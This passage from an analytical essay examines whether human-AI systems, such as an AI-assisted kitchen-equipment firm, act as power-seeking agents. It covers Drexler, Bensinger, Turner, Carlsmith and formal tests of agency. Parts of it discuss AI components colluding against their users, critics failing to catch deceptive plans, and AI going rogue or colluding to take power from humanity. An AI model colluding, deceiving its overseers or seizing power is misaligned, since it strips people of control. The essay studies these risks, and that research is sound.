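He also thinks that his opponents have the heavier burden of proof, because they must show that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerously autonomous, while he only has to show that some workable designs don't. This asks too much of his opponents. Someone who worries about power-seeking AI could grant that safe designs exist and still argue that enough people will build unsafe ones.

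In Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, AI systems compete to produce plans and point out problems, people use this advice to choose a plan, and specialised systems then carry it out as bounded tasks while others assess the results. He compares this to spaceflight, writing that spacecraft reach the Moon even though no one person understands everything and no unified agent controls the whole. But the example also supports the opposite view, because List would call a space agency an agent. Although knowledge and control were spread over thousands of people, anyone in the 1960s could correctly predict that NASA would keep trying to reach the Moon.

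### Objections and replies

One objection is that people will build unitary agents because they are useful. For example, someone might want to tell an AI system to make money and not hear from it until it has. Drexler replies that for a task such as building a factory or developing a drug, merging exploration, strategic decisions, execution and auditing into one opaque process would have significant drawbacks and would not really make the task simpler. He accepts unitary agents for driving and board games, where decisions come quickly and the task is narrow.

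The reply is convincing for a factory, whose owner must explain her decisions to a bank and a building inspector. It is less convincing for share trading, where a trader who reviews each decision will lose to one who doesn't, or for an owner who finds reviewing tedious. Either might stop reviewing decisions and think it worth losing some control.

According to *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, Drexler says little about when people would want agents even though capable non-agents exist. The guide also describes his work as an attempt to make readers aware of what they could build, which is not quite a prediction or a prescription. On that reading, the omission isn't a mistake, but it leaves forecasters without an answer.

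Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* lists dangerous agents among the threats, "whether autonomous and unitary or under human direction". In replies to critics, Drexler recommends using AI systems on bounded tasks in engineering, planning and testing to build strong defences before such agents appear. The defenders could then gather large resources first and limit what later adversaries could obtain. If this worked, it would contain power-seeking agents without preventing anyone from making them, but it would also require the defenders to accumulate a great deal of power themselves.

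Another objection is that the components might cooperate against their users. A critic whom Drexler quotes thinks that splitting AI into services either loses what makes it intelligent or keeps so much of that intelligence in one component that the component poses the whole safety problem. Drexler answers that he never assumed limited intelligence. He claims that collusion is fragile, even among superintelligent systems, under conditions that designers can easily create.

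According to *Reframing Superintelligence*, collusion among AI systems is harder when there are many of them, when they differ in history and objectives, and when a single defector can ruin the scheme. It is also harder when each system makes one decision without seeing most of what the others do, and when the systems don't share knowledge of their situation. Drexler thinks good engineering favours all of these conditions anyway. A designer who wants reliable answers will use several proposers and a variety of critics, run fixed copies without memories, and give each only the information its task requires.

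His case depends heavily on the variety of the critics. If ten critics each have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a deceptive plan, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3 per cent. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, that chance may stay near 70 per cent. Running ten copies of the best available model is cheaper than maintaining ten different ones, so users may well end up with many critics with little variety. The kitchen-equipment firm also falls short in another way, because its runs leave files for later runs, which gives the whole system a memory that no single run has.

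### Counting one owner as part of the system

In all of these arguments, the client is outside the system of AI services. Drexler describes how competing services look "from an external client's perspective", and in his later essays people supply the goals and pick the plans. His conclusion is about the AI systems, but a human-AI system also includes the client. He doesn't rework his arguments for that case, so the conclusions below are not his.

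In the first case, the owner of the kitchen-equipment firm still reads every proposal and controls every task. Each run acts only once, so it is trivially rational, but the firm acts thousands of times. In January a run recommends moving the steel-pan contract from supplier A to supplier B, at a cost of $500 in legal fees. In May another recommends C over B, and in October a third recommends A over C, for the same fee each time. No run has contradicted itself, yet the firm has spent $1,500 to return to supplier A. The argument about agents that act once doesn't apply to the firm. The coherence arguments address whether such losses push a firm towards having a single consistent goal.

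The argument from limited goals also fails for the system as a whole. Each run has a deadline, and a run with eight hours would waste six of them by working on faster computing. But the firm can plan as far ahead as its owner's ambitions extend. She can assign those six hours of work as a separate task, and thousands of later runs will benefit. The run that does this work isn't seeking power for itself, because faster computing is what it was asked to deliver. Drexler notes that the means Bostrom lists can be "intended services", and he claims only that bounded services can readily meet bounded human goals. Ever-growing profit is not a bounded goal. He separately warns of enormous risks from autonomous corporations that maximise profit without constraint, and *The Resource Frame* names profit maximisation by "AI/corporate entities" as one route to dangerous behaviour.

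A system of AI services has no separate utilities to add up, because the owner makes the decisions. If the drafter recommends buying and the critic recommends waiting, the owner reads both reports and decides according to her own goals. Similarly, a person may argue both sides of a question in her head without having two sets of goals. Disagreement among the services helps the owner choose the option that best serves her goals.

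The point about communication partly holds. When the owner consults one system and then its competitor, she is now carrying out part of the firm's own reasoning. For everyone else, whether the point holds depends on how she runs the firm. A supplier who must deal with her personally faces a single negotiator. A supplier who can send documents straight to the AI run that checks prices might exploit that access with a misleading invoice, which he couldn't do with a single agent. But a company with a gullible clerk in accounts has the same weakness, and economists still model such companies as agents. The firm's structure is therefore a reason to expect particular mistakes, but it gives little reason to expect the firm to be less ambitious.

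Drexler's safeguards against collusion, such as varied critics, protect the owner from runs that deceive her, but they don't protect a competitor she wants to drive out of business. They may well help her do it, because plans that survive good criticism tend to work. His case shows that the AI systems need not be a rival source of ambition, and that she can redirect them or stop whenever she likes. Until she does, the firm will gather resources as her ambition requires, whether we call her or the whole system the agent.

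### Counting several people who disagree

Adding up utilities becomes a real problem again if the owner has two partners who can also assign tasks. The owner wants the firm to grow forever, the first partner wants to draw his share of the profits and fund a museum, and the second wants steady jobs for the people in her town. A merger that would double the firm and close the local warehouse is best for the owner and worst for the second partner, and there is no neutral scale for comparing the gain with the loss. The partners can adopt a rule, such as majority voting, but a different rule might give a different answer for the same three people. A formal test can address whether such a group ever counts as one agent.

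It also matters which partner an outsider talks to. A supplier who wants a ten-year contract can approach the partner who likes stability and avoid the one who wants cash. Each partner can also use AI to strengthen a case against the others, so better AI may be as likely to sharpen their disagreements as to settle them.

Drexler's remark that rational agents can reach outcomes that are bad for all of them applies to the firm. Suppose each of the three partners can order an extra market study for $900 from the common budget. The study is worth $500 to the partner who orders it and nothing to the others. A partner who orders one pays a third of the cost, $300, and ends up $200 better off. If all three order one, each gains $500 but pays $900, and ends up $400 worse off. A single owner with the same budget would order none, so someone who modelled the firm as one agent pursuing profit would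 not predict these studies.

So Drexler's case is much stronger for a divided group than for one owner. But a divided group may still seek power, because money serves most goals, including conflicting ones. Imag

ine a firm can buy a supplier at a price it would earn back in a year. A partner who wants growth, one who wants a museum and one who wants local jobs all have a reason to vote for the purchase, provided they have already settled how to share the proceeds. Instrumental convergence, applied to each partner separately, predicts that they will agree on this more easily than on almost anything else.

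The partners are likely to disagree when a purchase would change who controls the firm. If the lobbying office would answer only to the first partner, the other two have reason to oppose it, even though it would give the firm more influence. A divided firm would therefore probably accumulate money quickly, because the partners can split it, but be slower to acquire kinds of power that only one partner can hold.

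## The case that what matters is how plans are chosen

One can predict that the three partners will vote together to buy the supplier without deciding whether they are a single agent. The third position generalises from such cases, holding that one can forecast what a human-AI system will do by looking at the plans open to it and how it chooses among them. People who take this position disagree about how much of the danger comes from the plans and how much from the way the system chooses.

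### Dangerous plans and whoever picks them

Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, argues in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) that nearly all of the danger from advanced AI lies in the plans. He defines a plan as a sequence of actions that pushes the world towards some state that is hard enough to reach. He thinks the danger comes from the task itself rather than from something murky about agents or self-awareness.

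Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans that could be written in some formal language, weighted by length. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve something far beyond present technology, such as a fast computer emulation of a human brain. He thinks that pressing a button to carry it out would very probably kill everyone. A project that hard usually requires knowledge and technology that could also do many other dangerous things. The plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and removing threats. People's bodies, and the food, water and air they need, are resources, and people are a threat because they might build a rival AI with a different plan. He accepts that some successful plans are safe, but thinks the vast majority are not.

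If he is right, the choice of unit hardly matters. A plan that uses up the world's fresh water is equally deadly whether one machine carries it out or an owner divides it into ten thousand bounded tasks. Drexler's schedules, budgets and monitors would not change the plan's steps unless somebody refused to carry one out.

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on power-seeking AI, replied in January 2026 that Bensinger's claim is a different one from instrumental convergence. The word "most" applies to different things in the two claims:

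- **Instrumental convergence** is about goals. For most goals that one could give a system, the system picks a plan that gains power.
- **Success-conditioned convergence**, as Turner calls Bensinger's claim, is about plans. For a given hard goal, most of the plans that would achieve it are dangerous.

The partners' vote illustrates instrumental convergence, because three different goals lead to the same purchase. The other claim is about the plans for a single goal. Suppose the kitchen-equipment owner wants her pans in every kitchen in Europe within five years. The claim would be that most plans that could achieve this would seriously harm somebody.

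Turner mainly argues that neither claim predicts anything until we specify how the system gets from a goal to a plan. Bensinger's random draw is one way to specify this, and it already assumes something about the chooser. If each extra bit of length halves a plan's chance of being drawn, adding a twenty-bit instruction to spare bystanders makes a plan about a million times less likely, even though a decent person would always prefer the longer plan.

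What the world does determine, Turner says, is how much a careful chooser has to give up. Let $P$ be all the available plans and $S$ the safe ones. The "alignment tax" is the difference that safety makes to the best available chance of success:

$$\text{tax}=\max_{x\in P}\Pr(\text{success}\mid x)-\max_{x\in S}\Pr(\text{success}\mid x)$$

Suppose the owner's best plan has a 60 per cent chance of success but ruins several towns, and her best harmless plan has a 45 per cent chance. The tax is then 15 percentage points. The market determines the size of the tax, but not whether she will accept the lower chance.

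Turner considers two extremes. If every route to success is harmful, as with the goal of torturing everyone for ever, the danger is in the task, whoever pursues it. If safe routes are easy to find, the tax is zero and any danger comes from whatever chooses the plan. Bensinger's example of brain emulation falls in between, because he thinks safe plans for it exist but are rare. Firms that refuse the tax might drive out those that accept it, but Turner replies that this is an argument about economic competition, and that it too depends on how systems trade safety against success.

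The proportion of dangerous plans still matters when the chooser is careful, because careful choosers make mistakes. Suppose one successful plan in a thousand is safe. The owner's AI critics approve every safe plan, but wrongly approve one dangerous plan in a hundred. Out of a thousand successful plans, they approve about eleven, and about ten of those are dangerous. The owner could sincerely insist on safety and still end up with a dangerous plan about nine times out of ten. Turner thinks one could reasonably make a similar conjecture, that optimising hard for success will by default produce systems that select dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them.

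The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and nobody has a real one. A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* doubted that most plans would be lethal even in Bensinger's random draw, if the only condition is that the plan succeeds.

Separately, Bensinger expects current machine learning to produce things more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilisation of human geniuses, though he grants neither is a particularly good approximation. He thinks people's plans seem safe to us because they are weak, or because they come from human brains with heavily overlapping values. The AI researcher Quintin Pope objected that one can describe any way of generating plans as random sampling with some set of probabilities. The argument therefore needs specific claims about those probabilities and how they differ from the ones behind human plans.

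In a human-AI system, the choice of plan depends on both the AI and the person. The AI runs propose plans, and the owner approves some of them. She can ask a run how a sensible manager would do the job. As another commenter pointed out, the plans that an AI system predicts people would use are a very different set from all the plans that would work. Her approvals narrow the set further, and how far depends on her scruples and how carefully she reads. The unit therefore matters, because the same model might settle on one plan when she directs it and another when nobody does.

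### Procedures that one can redirect

We can still draw some conclusions about the choice without knowing much about the chooser. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved a theorem about retargetable choice procedures, in which changing the goal can change the outcome. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but he can end up with either a cherry or an apple if he goes right.

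A project in the kitchen-equipment firm can have the same structure. The owner has been trying out a delivery service in one town. She can close it and keep the money, or she can expand it, after which it could become either a regional delivery company or a chain of showrooms. There are six ways to rank the three outcomes:

| Her ranking, best first | The firm aims for her first choice | A fixed rule forbids expansion |
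|---|---|---|
| Close, delivery, showrooms | Closes | Closes |
| Close, showrooms, delivery | Closes | Closes |
| Delivery, close, showrooms | Expands | Closes |
| Delivery, showrooms, close | Expands | Closes |
| Showrooms, close, delivery | Expands | Closes |
| Showrooms, delivery, close | Expands | Closes |

A firm that aims for whichever outcome she ranks first expands under four of the six rankings. It expands under none of them if a fixed rule forbids expansion. Turner and Tadepalli would call expansion power-seeking because it keeps more outcomes available.

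The general result replaces the ranking with a parameter $\theta$, which can be any input that affects the choice. Let $A$ be the smaller set of outcomes (here, closing) and $B$ the larger one, and let $p(B\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the procedure ends in $B$ when its input is $\theta$. In the simplest case, the procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is some fixed way of swapping outcomes that turns every input favouring $A$ into one favouring $B$. It is retargetable $n$ times over if, for each input favouring $A$, there are $n$ such swaps, and they never produce the same new input twice. The theorem then states that

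$$\#\{\theta: p(B\mid\theta)>p(A\mid\theta)\}\;\ge\; n\cdot\#\{\theta: p(A\mid\theta)>p(B\mid\theta)\}$$

where the count covers all the versions of an input that one can get by rearranging the outcomes, such as the six rankings above.

The proof works by counting rankings. Two rankings have closing at the top. Swapping closing with delivery in those two gives the two rankings with delivery at the top, and swapping closing with showrooms gives the two with showrooms at the top. These four rankings are all different, so at least twice as many rankings have an outcome of expansion at the top as have closing there. If expansion led to nine possible outcomes instead of two, a firm that aimed for her first choice would expand under nine rankings in ten.

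This proof does not require the chooser to be good at getting what it aims for. An earlier theorem from 2021 covered only optimal policies, but Turner and Tadepalli need only the effect of the swaps. Suppose the firm is clumsy and achieves the owner's first choice 70 per cent of the time and each of the other two outcomes 15 per cent of the time. If she ranks closing first, the firm expands 30 per cent of the time. Otherwise it expands 85 per cent of the time. Expansion is still more likely than closing under the same four rankings.

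Even drawing lots trivially counts as retargetable, because if two of three equally likely outcomes involve expanding, the firm expands two-thirds of the time whatever she wants. The theorem can therefore show that a procedure tends to keep more options open without showing that anything wanted those options. This lets people use the theorem without arguing about agency, but it also means the term "power-seeking" somewhat overstates the result.

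Competence affects whether one can redirect a procedure. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores rooms and collects items such as keys and swords. The 2015 learning algorithm DQN is too poor at exploring to get out of the first room, so no choice of rewards will make it leave. An algorithm that can explore a few more rooms will find a sword as well as the key in the first room. If it stays in the first room because keys earn more than swords, one can swap the two rewards and it will go to the sword instead. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that algorithms often impress us because we can redirect them like this.

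Better AI should have a similar effect on the firm. If the owner lacks the staff to open showrooms in forty cities, she might have to abandon the project even if she ranks it first. Once AI runs can find the sites, draft the leases and recruit the managers, changing her ranking changes the outcome.

### How the owner makes the whole system retargetable

Turner and Tadepalli find it less concerning when a procedure's immediate actions can be redirected than when its final outcomes can. For example, if only one opening move in a game avoids death, a procedure that is easily redirected among opening moves will usually make a fatal one. A bounded task run can be redirected mostly in what it produces. It drafts a lease or a closure notice, depending on the request, and has no lasting preference about what happens to the delivery service.

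The owner does have such a preference, and she orders leases or closure notices accordingly. If she changes her ranking of the outcomes, the sequence of tasks and the project's outcome change too. A human-AI system can therefore meet the theorem's condition through its principal, whose goals can vary, even if no AI component has a lasting goal. Drexler's safeguards may strengthen this effect, because the owner can redirect the firm more easily when runs reliably do what she asks.

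On this position, her decision to go sailing at sixty is just a new input to a retargetable procedure, and the firm winds down. The view that the whole is an agent predicts instead that the firm would have a reason to stop her. The theorem suggests that firms like hers will expand under most goals an owner might have, but it gives no reason to think they would resist an owner who wanted to stop.

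Once she has stopped reading the weekly list from the planning run, a change in her ranking no longer makes much difference. But a bookkeeper could still redirect the firm, perhaps without meaning to, by changing the figures the planning run uses to rank its proposals.

The effect of a rule against expansion also depends on who can change it. If a bank imposes the rule as a condition of a loan she can't get out of, the firm closes the project whatever she prefers. If the rule is only her own resolution, and she would drop it as soon as she wanted showrooms, the firm behaves as if there were no rule. Whether the firm is retargetable therefore depends on whether the rule counts as part of the procedure or as one of her choices.

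Nobody draws an owner's goals at random, so four rankings out of six also doesn't mean a two-in-three chance of expansion. Carlsmith (2024) makes a related point in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, using a comparison from Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, but that is a bad reason to expect a particular car not to work. Arguments about most possible motivations become weak once people can select the motivations they want. Asking this owner would be a better way to forecast what she will do. The theorem is more useful for forecasting what thousands of people will do with capable AI systems when their individual goals are unknown, though even then some goals will be far more common than others.

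### What has to be in place for a firm to seek power

Choosing to expand a delivery service is also far from dangerous power-seeking. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith (2025) sets out three groups of prerequisites for dangerous power-seeking, which concern agency, motivation and incentives. He focuses on AI systems that "go rogue", meaning that they gain or keep power in problematic and unintended ways. He says that if an AI agent consists of more modular AI parts, his discussion still applies to the agent as a whole.

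Counting a person among the parts goes beyond what he says, and it requires one change. The owner intends most of what her firm does, so the power in question has to be power that other people would object to the firm having. With that change, different parts of the firm can meet different prerequisites:

| Prerequisite | What it requires | What meets it in the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | A search for plans, and criteria for choosing among them | AI runs do the searching, and the owner supplies the criteria |
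| Agency | Behaviour that follows from the planning | Her approvals, which turn a plan into tasks |
| Agency | Enough consistency to carry the plan out | The list of remaining tasks, the files and her persistence |
| Agency | Consideration of plans that seize power | An AI run or the owner |
| Motivation | Concern for outcomes in the world | The owner |
| Motivation | A long enough time horizon | The owner |
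| Incentive | Seizing power looks better than the best alternative | Her values, together with what the AI makes possible |

A bounded run falls short most clearly on time horizon because it has a deadline, but the owner may have thirty years to use whatever the firm acquires. The AI can also make up for her weaknesses. Carlsmith notes that people resolve to go to the gym every day and then don't. The owner needs much less resolve if she only has to approve a list of tasks.

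Working together may also bring bad plans to her attention. Carlsmith imagines a sociopath with no sense of guilt who never thinks of robbing his elderly neighbour, although it would be well worth doing by his own standards. An unscrupulous owner might never think of forging safety complaints against a rival, but if she asks a run for every possible way to increase her market share, forgery may be on the list. The firm would then have considered it, even though the run doesn't have the goal of increasing her market share and she might not have had the idea herself.

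That leaves incentives, which Carlsmith thinks people often analyse too little, including in some of his own earlier work. Like Thorstad with his bank, he doesn't think the usefulness of money settles whether someone will steal it. An employee who could hack her company's payment system also has to weigh the chance of getting caught, the lying it would take and how much she likes her job.

One can put his considerations into a rough inequality. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt to gain power succeeds, $G$ the value of success, $I$ the chooser's aversion to what the attempt involves, $L$ the loss if it fails, and $H$ the value of the best honest alternative. The attempt is worthwhile by the chooser's own lights if

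$$pG-I-(1-p)L>H$$

For the forged complaints, let $G$ be 10, $I$ be 4, $L$ be 6 and $H$ be 1. If the owner has an even chance of success, the left side is 5 − 4 − 3 = −2, which is less than $H$, so she runs an honest business. AI could change her decision in two ways. More skilful forgeries might raise $p$ to 0.9, which makes the left side 4.4. Or she might approve a vaguely worded plan without finding out what it involves, which removes her aversion, $I$, from the calculation. The left side is then 2 even at the original odds, and the firm goes ahead with the forgeries.

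But AI may also make honest business more profitable. If it raises $H$ from 1 to 5, the forgeries are no longer worthwhile, even at the better odds. We can't tell which of these effects will be largest just from the fact that power is useful.

According to Carlsmith, the classic arguments avoid this difficulty by assuming an AI system that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such a system hardly needs to worry about failure and can usually find a route that doesn't involve anything it objects to. The kitchen-equipment firm, like any ordinary firm that uses AI, isn't in that position. Someone has to compare the options such a firm actually has, and who makes that comparison matters a good deal.

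### Harm that needs no agent

People can also lose control of the future without any agent seeking to take it from them. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a world in which small firms can afford AI systems that compete for people's attention and money as intensely as Facebook does. Thousands of these narrow systems spread and become difficult or impossible to uproot. He contrasts this with a future in which highly intelligent AI agents collude and take power from people to pursue their own goals. He considers both scenarios too specific to come true in detail, but in both, humanity has effectively lost control.

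Only the scenario with the colluding agents depends on instrumental convergence, because those agents take power as a means to their goals. In the other scenario, each system captures attention because that is its task, and the loss of control is a side effect of thousands of systems doing this at once. Instrumental convergence may help explain why each firm wants its customers' money, but no firm's plan requires control over humanity, and none has to seek it.

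## When a goal attributed to the whole predicts anything

The goal of ever-growing profit fits everything the kitchen-equipment firm has bought, but so do many other goals, such as making exactly those purchases in exactly that order. Drexler points out that some utility function fits any single choice. The same is true of thousands of choices, so no record of the firm's behaviour could rule out that last goal.

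*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how easily a goal can fit a system. A broken thermostat that sets every room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting rooms to 20 degrees. A rock fits the goal of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock.

This triviality problem matters for instrumental convergence because the argument requires a goal that resources would help achieve. Indifference to every outcome, another of Drexler's examples, also fits any behaviour, but an indifferent system has no use for resources. Before concluding that a human-AI system will seek power, one needs to attribute a goal to it that its behaviour could have contradicted.

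### Tests for a single system

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A device description is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as "if the room is colder than the setting, heat it". An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system mostly does what serves it best. Any system has descriptions of both kinds, so they ask which kind makes the observed behaviour more probable. If the two start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

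$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})+P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{device})}$$

where each probability on the right is a weighted average over many descriptions of that kind. A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since both descriptions are about equally short. The network that picks moves for the Go program AlphaGo is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers if one describes it as a device, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

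The test compared agent and device descriptions of a triangle moving through a small grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent description by about 940 to one. When it only turned at each wall, they favoured the device description, although an onlooker might have said that it wanted to avoid walls. Another triangle, which headed for one balloon and then turned back and went to a different one, counted as an agent only if the agent descriptions allowed for a change of goal. Similarly, an observer who assumes one constant goal might misjudge a firm whose owner spends a year expanding and the next year renovating.

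This test can mislead because it uses only what a system actually does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. If the pipe were wider, the rock would be no bigger. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit, by contrast, would probably change them if it knew that customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper therefore defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently.

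In one example, a mouse stands between two squares, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. The mouse can step left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the other way. Stepping right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent, and stepping left gets it 30 per cent of the time. If someone starts putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, a mouse that wants cheese and has a chance to learn of the change will start going left.

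By this definition a thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, whose policies stop changing when training ends. This suggests that a human-AI system could be an agent even if its AI parts are not, because the owner can play the designers' role by rewriting the tasks when circumstances change.

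MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. For a given goal, they work out what behaviour to expect at each level of competence, assuming as little else as possible. The score is the amount by which the best of these predictions beats random guessing. Suppose a mouse chooses between two directions and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Its score for the goal of getting cheese is

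$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2-\ln 0.5\approx 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores about 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. The goal of total indifference also scores zero for any mouse, because it predicts its behaviour no better than chance. MacDermott and colleagues can exclude the goal of doing exactly what one did by considering only goals about results, not about the system's own actions.

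They also found that an optimal system's score for a goal fell as they made the goal easier to achieve, because more policies would then achieve it by accident. If every kitchen shop in the country made money last year, this firm's profit is weak evidence that it seeks profit.

One of their theorems bears on instrumental goals. If a system's choices can affect a later result only through some intermediate result, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate result as towards the later one. For example, if the firm's choices this year can affect next year's profit only through what it owns in December, then on this measure the firm is at least as goal-directed towards its December holdings as towards next year's profit. Its behaviour alone may not show whether the holdings are a goal in themselves.

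The score also depends on the conditions under which someone observes the system. While sales and profit rise together, a firm that seeks either one will score well for both. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, may distinguish the real goal from one that merely correlates with it.

### Where the observer draws the line

These tests assume that we know which system we are testing. Abel and colleagues argue that any judgement of agency depends on four choices: where the system ends, whether its actions originate inside it, which goals count as meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They recall Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which one can treat as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. They call the four choices together a reference frame and describe them as arbitrary.

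The choice about adaptation is hard to make for AI runs because whether the rule has changed depends on what the observer counts as an input. Suppose a language model with fixed weights receives a news report that a port is on strike and recommends a different supplier. If the observer counts the report as an input, the model has applied the same rule to new information, but if the observer counts only the price list, the rule seems to have changed.

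Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, also deny that goal-directedness can be an objective measure, arguing that it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask how finely one should specify a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it might want to eat it now or be satisfied with having it for later. For the firm, the goal could be profit this quarter, profit over thirty years, or whatever number the bookkeeper enters under "profit".

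This is less of a problem for forecasting than it sounds. A forecaster can use either of two descriptions of a goal if they lead to the same predictions in every case that matters. Otherwise, someone can look for a case where the predictions differ. For instance, paying the bookkeeper to inflate the figures would raise recorded profit but not actual profit. Observers can choose different frames, but one frame may predict better than another. Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive power as a possible principle for choosing a frame, drawing on Dennett's intentional stance.

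Rajcic and Søgaard raise a harder problem, arguing that measuring goal-directedness becomes computationally intractable once it takes into account how agents influence each other. For example, two mice can smell the same cheese and watch each other move. If one heads away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do, and so on. An owner and her AI runs influence each other in this way, since she decides what to ask for next after seeing the last result.

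### A model of the parts and a model of the whole

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test for groups whose members respond to one another. Roughly, a group counts as a collective agent if a simpler model that replaces the group with one rational agent predicts what the group does, including after someone interferes with its parts.

The analysis starts with a causal model that has two layers. One layer contains events, such as the owner approving an offer on Tuesday. The other contains the rules behind the events, such as her policy of approving any purchase that should pay for itself within three years. Rules can respond to other rules, and the model records which respond to which. For example, if her bank starts charging more for loans, she may shorten the three years to two.

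A part of the model is an agent, relative to some utility function, if its rule is a rational response to every possible setting of the other rules. In the main version, a rational response is a best response, meaning that the rule gives the highest expected utility when the other rules are held fixed. The framework also allows other standards of rationality.

Jørgensen and colleagues point out that, by this definition, everything is an agent with a constant utility function. They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that also behaves differently in at least two settings of the other rules, given the same observations. A thermostat doesn't qualify if it switches on at 18 degrees whatever the heater does.

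This condition is only a minimum. A firm that changed suppliers at every new moon would still meet it if we gave the firm a constant utility function, because any change in behaviour is compatible with being indifferent between all outcomes. To be informative, the goal must also rule out some of the ways the behaviour could have changed.

The last requirement connects the two models. Let $V$ stand for the events in the detailed model of the parts and $V^*$ for those in the simple model of the whole. A mapping $\tau$ summarises detailed events as simple ones, for example by adding up a month's purchases. Another mapping, $\omega$, translates an intervention $y$ on the rules of the parts into an intervention on the rules of the whole. The simple model is a valid abstraction if

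$$P_{\text{parts}}\big(\tau(V)\mid \text{do}(y)\big)=P_{\text{whole}}\big(V^*\mid \text{do}(\omega(y))\big)$$

for every intervention that $\omega$ covers, including the intervention of doing nothing. In words, one can interfere with the parts and summarise what happens, or one can translate the interference and apply it to the simple model, and the results should agree. (If either model has several possible equilibria, the two sets of results have to match.) In a strong abstraction, every intervention on the simple model also corresponds to something that one could do to the parts.

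### An actor and a critic

Actor-critic systems, a common type of reinforcement learning system, show how a whole can have a goal that neither of its parts has. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its utility depends only on the accuracy of its predictions, not on the size of the reward. The actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward, and its utility is that prediction rather than the actual reward.

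Suppose there are two actions. The first leads to state X 20 per cent of the time and otherwise to state Y, while the second leads to X 90 per cent of the time. Reward follows X with probability 0.6 and Y with probability 0.1. An accurate critic predicts an average reward of 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.20, for the first action, and 0.55 for the second. Now suppose someone swaps the rewards of the two states:

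| | Prediction for the first action | Prediction for the second action | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X pays more | 0.20 | 0.55 | Second |
| Y pays more | 0.50 | 0.15 | First |

A model with a single reward-maximising agent and no critic would have predicted both choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all settings of the probabilities, so the single-agent model is a strong abstraction of the two-part system.

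This matters for safety because someone who checked only the parts would miss an incentive that the whole system has. A standard method for reading incentives off causal diagrams suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence the state, but the single-agent model shows that the whole system does, since the state determines the reward.

In the kitchen-equipment firm, one run might estimate how much each supplier would earn the firm, and be judged only on accuracy. Another might recommend the supplier with the highest estimate. Neither run has profit as its goal, but together they would choose like a buyer who wants profit. This is compatible with Drexler's claim that a set of services is not necessarily an agent just because each one is rational, but it shows that limiting each service's job does not guarantee that the combination will lack a wider goal.

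The single-agent model leaves out the critic, however, so it cannot predict the effects of tampering with the critic. If someone reversed the critic's estimates, the actor would pick the worse action, and nobody could have predicted this from the goal of maximising reward. How well an abstraction predicts behaviour therefore depends partly on which interventions it is meant to cover.

The example also leaves open which parts the agent includes. In the single-agent model, the agent's decision corresponds to the actor's action, and the critic is not modelled as a separate agent. One could call the result either "the actor and critic together" or "an actor with a good adviser". The same ambiguity arises between a firm and its well-advised owner.

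### Parts that cannot form an agent

Proposition 16 of the paper gives conditions under which a group can't be a non-trivial agent:

1. The model of the whole is a strong abstraction of the model of the parts.
2. The summary keeps apart everything that the whole can observe when it decides, so no two different observations by the parts become one observation by the whole.
3. None of the parts that make up the whole's decision has a rule that responds to other rules. Each part follows the same rule whatever the others do.

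To prove this, take any two settings of the other rules in the simple model. By the first condition, interventions on the detailed model could produce both. By the third, the parts would follow the same rules in both settings, so they would respond to the same observations in the same way. The second condition ensures that this is still true after the summary. The whole therefore behaves identically in any two settings, but a non-trivial agent must behave differently in some.

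Without the second condition, a fixed rule can seem to adapt. Suppose a script orders 50 pans when demand is high and 100 when it is very high, and the summary labels both levels "strong". In spring most strong demand is only high, so the firm mostly orders 50 pans, but by December most of it is very high, so the firm mostly orders 100. Someone who saw only the summary would conclude that the firm had changed its response to strong demand, although the script is the same.

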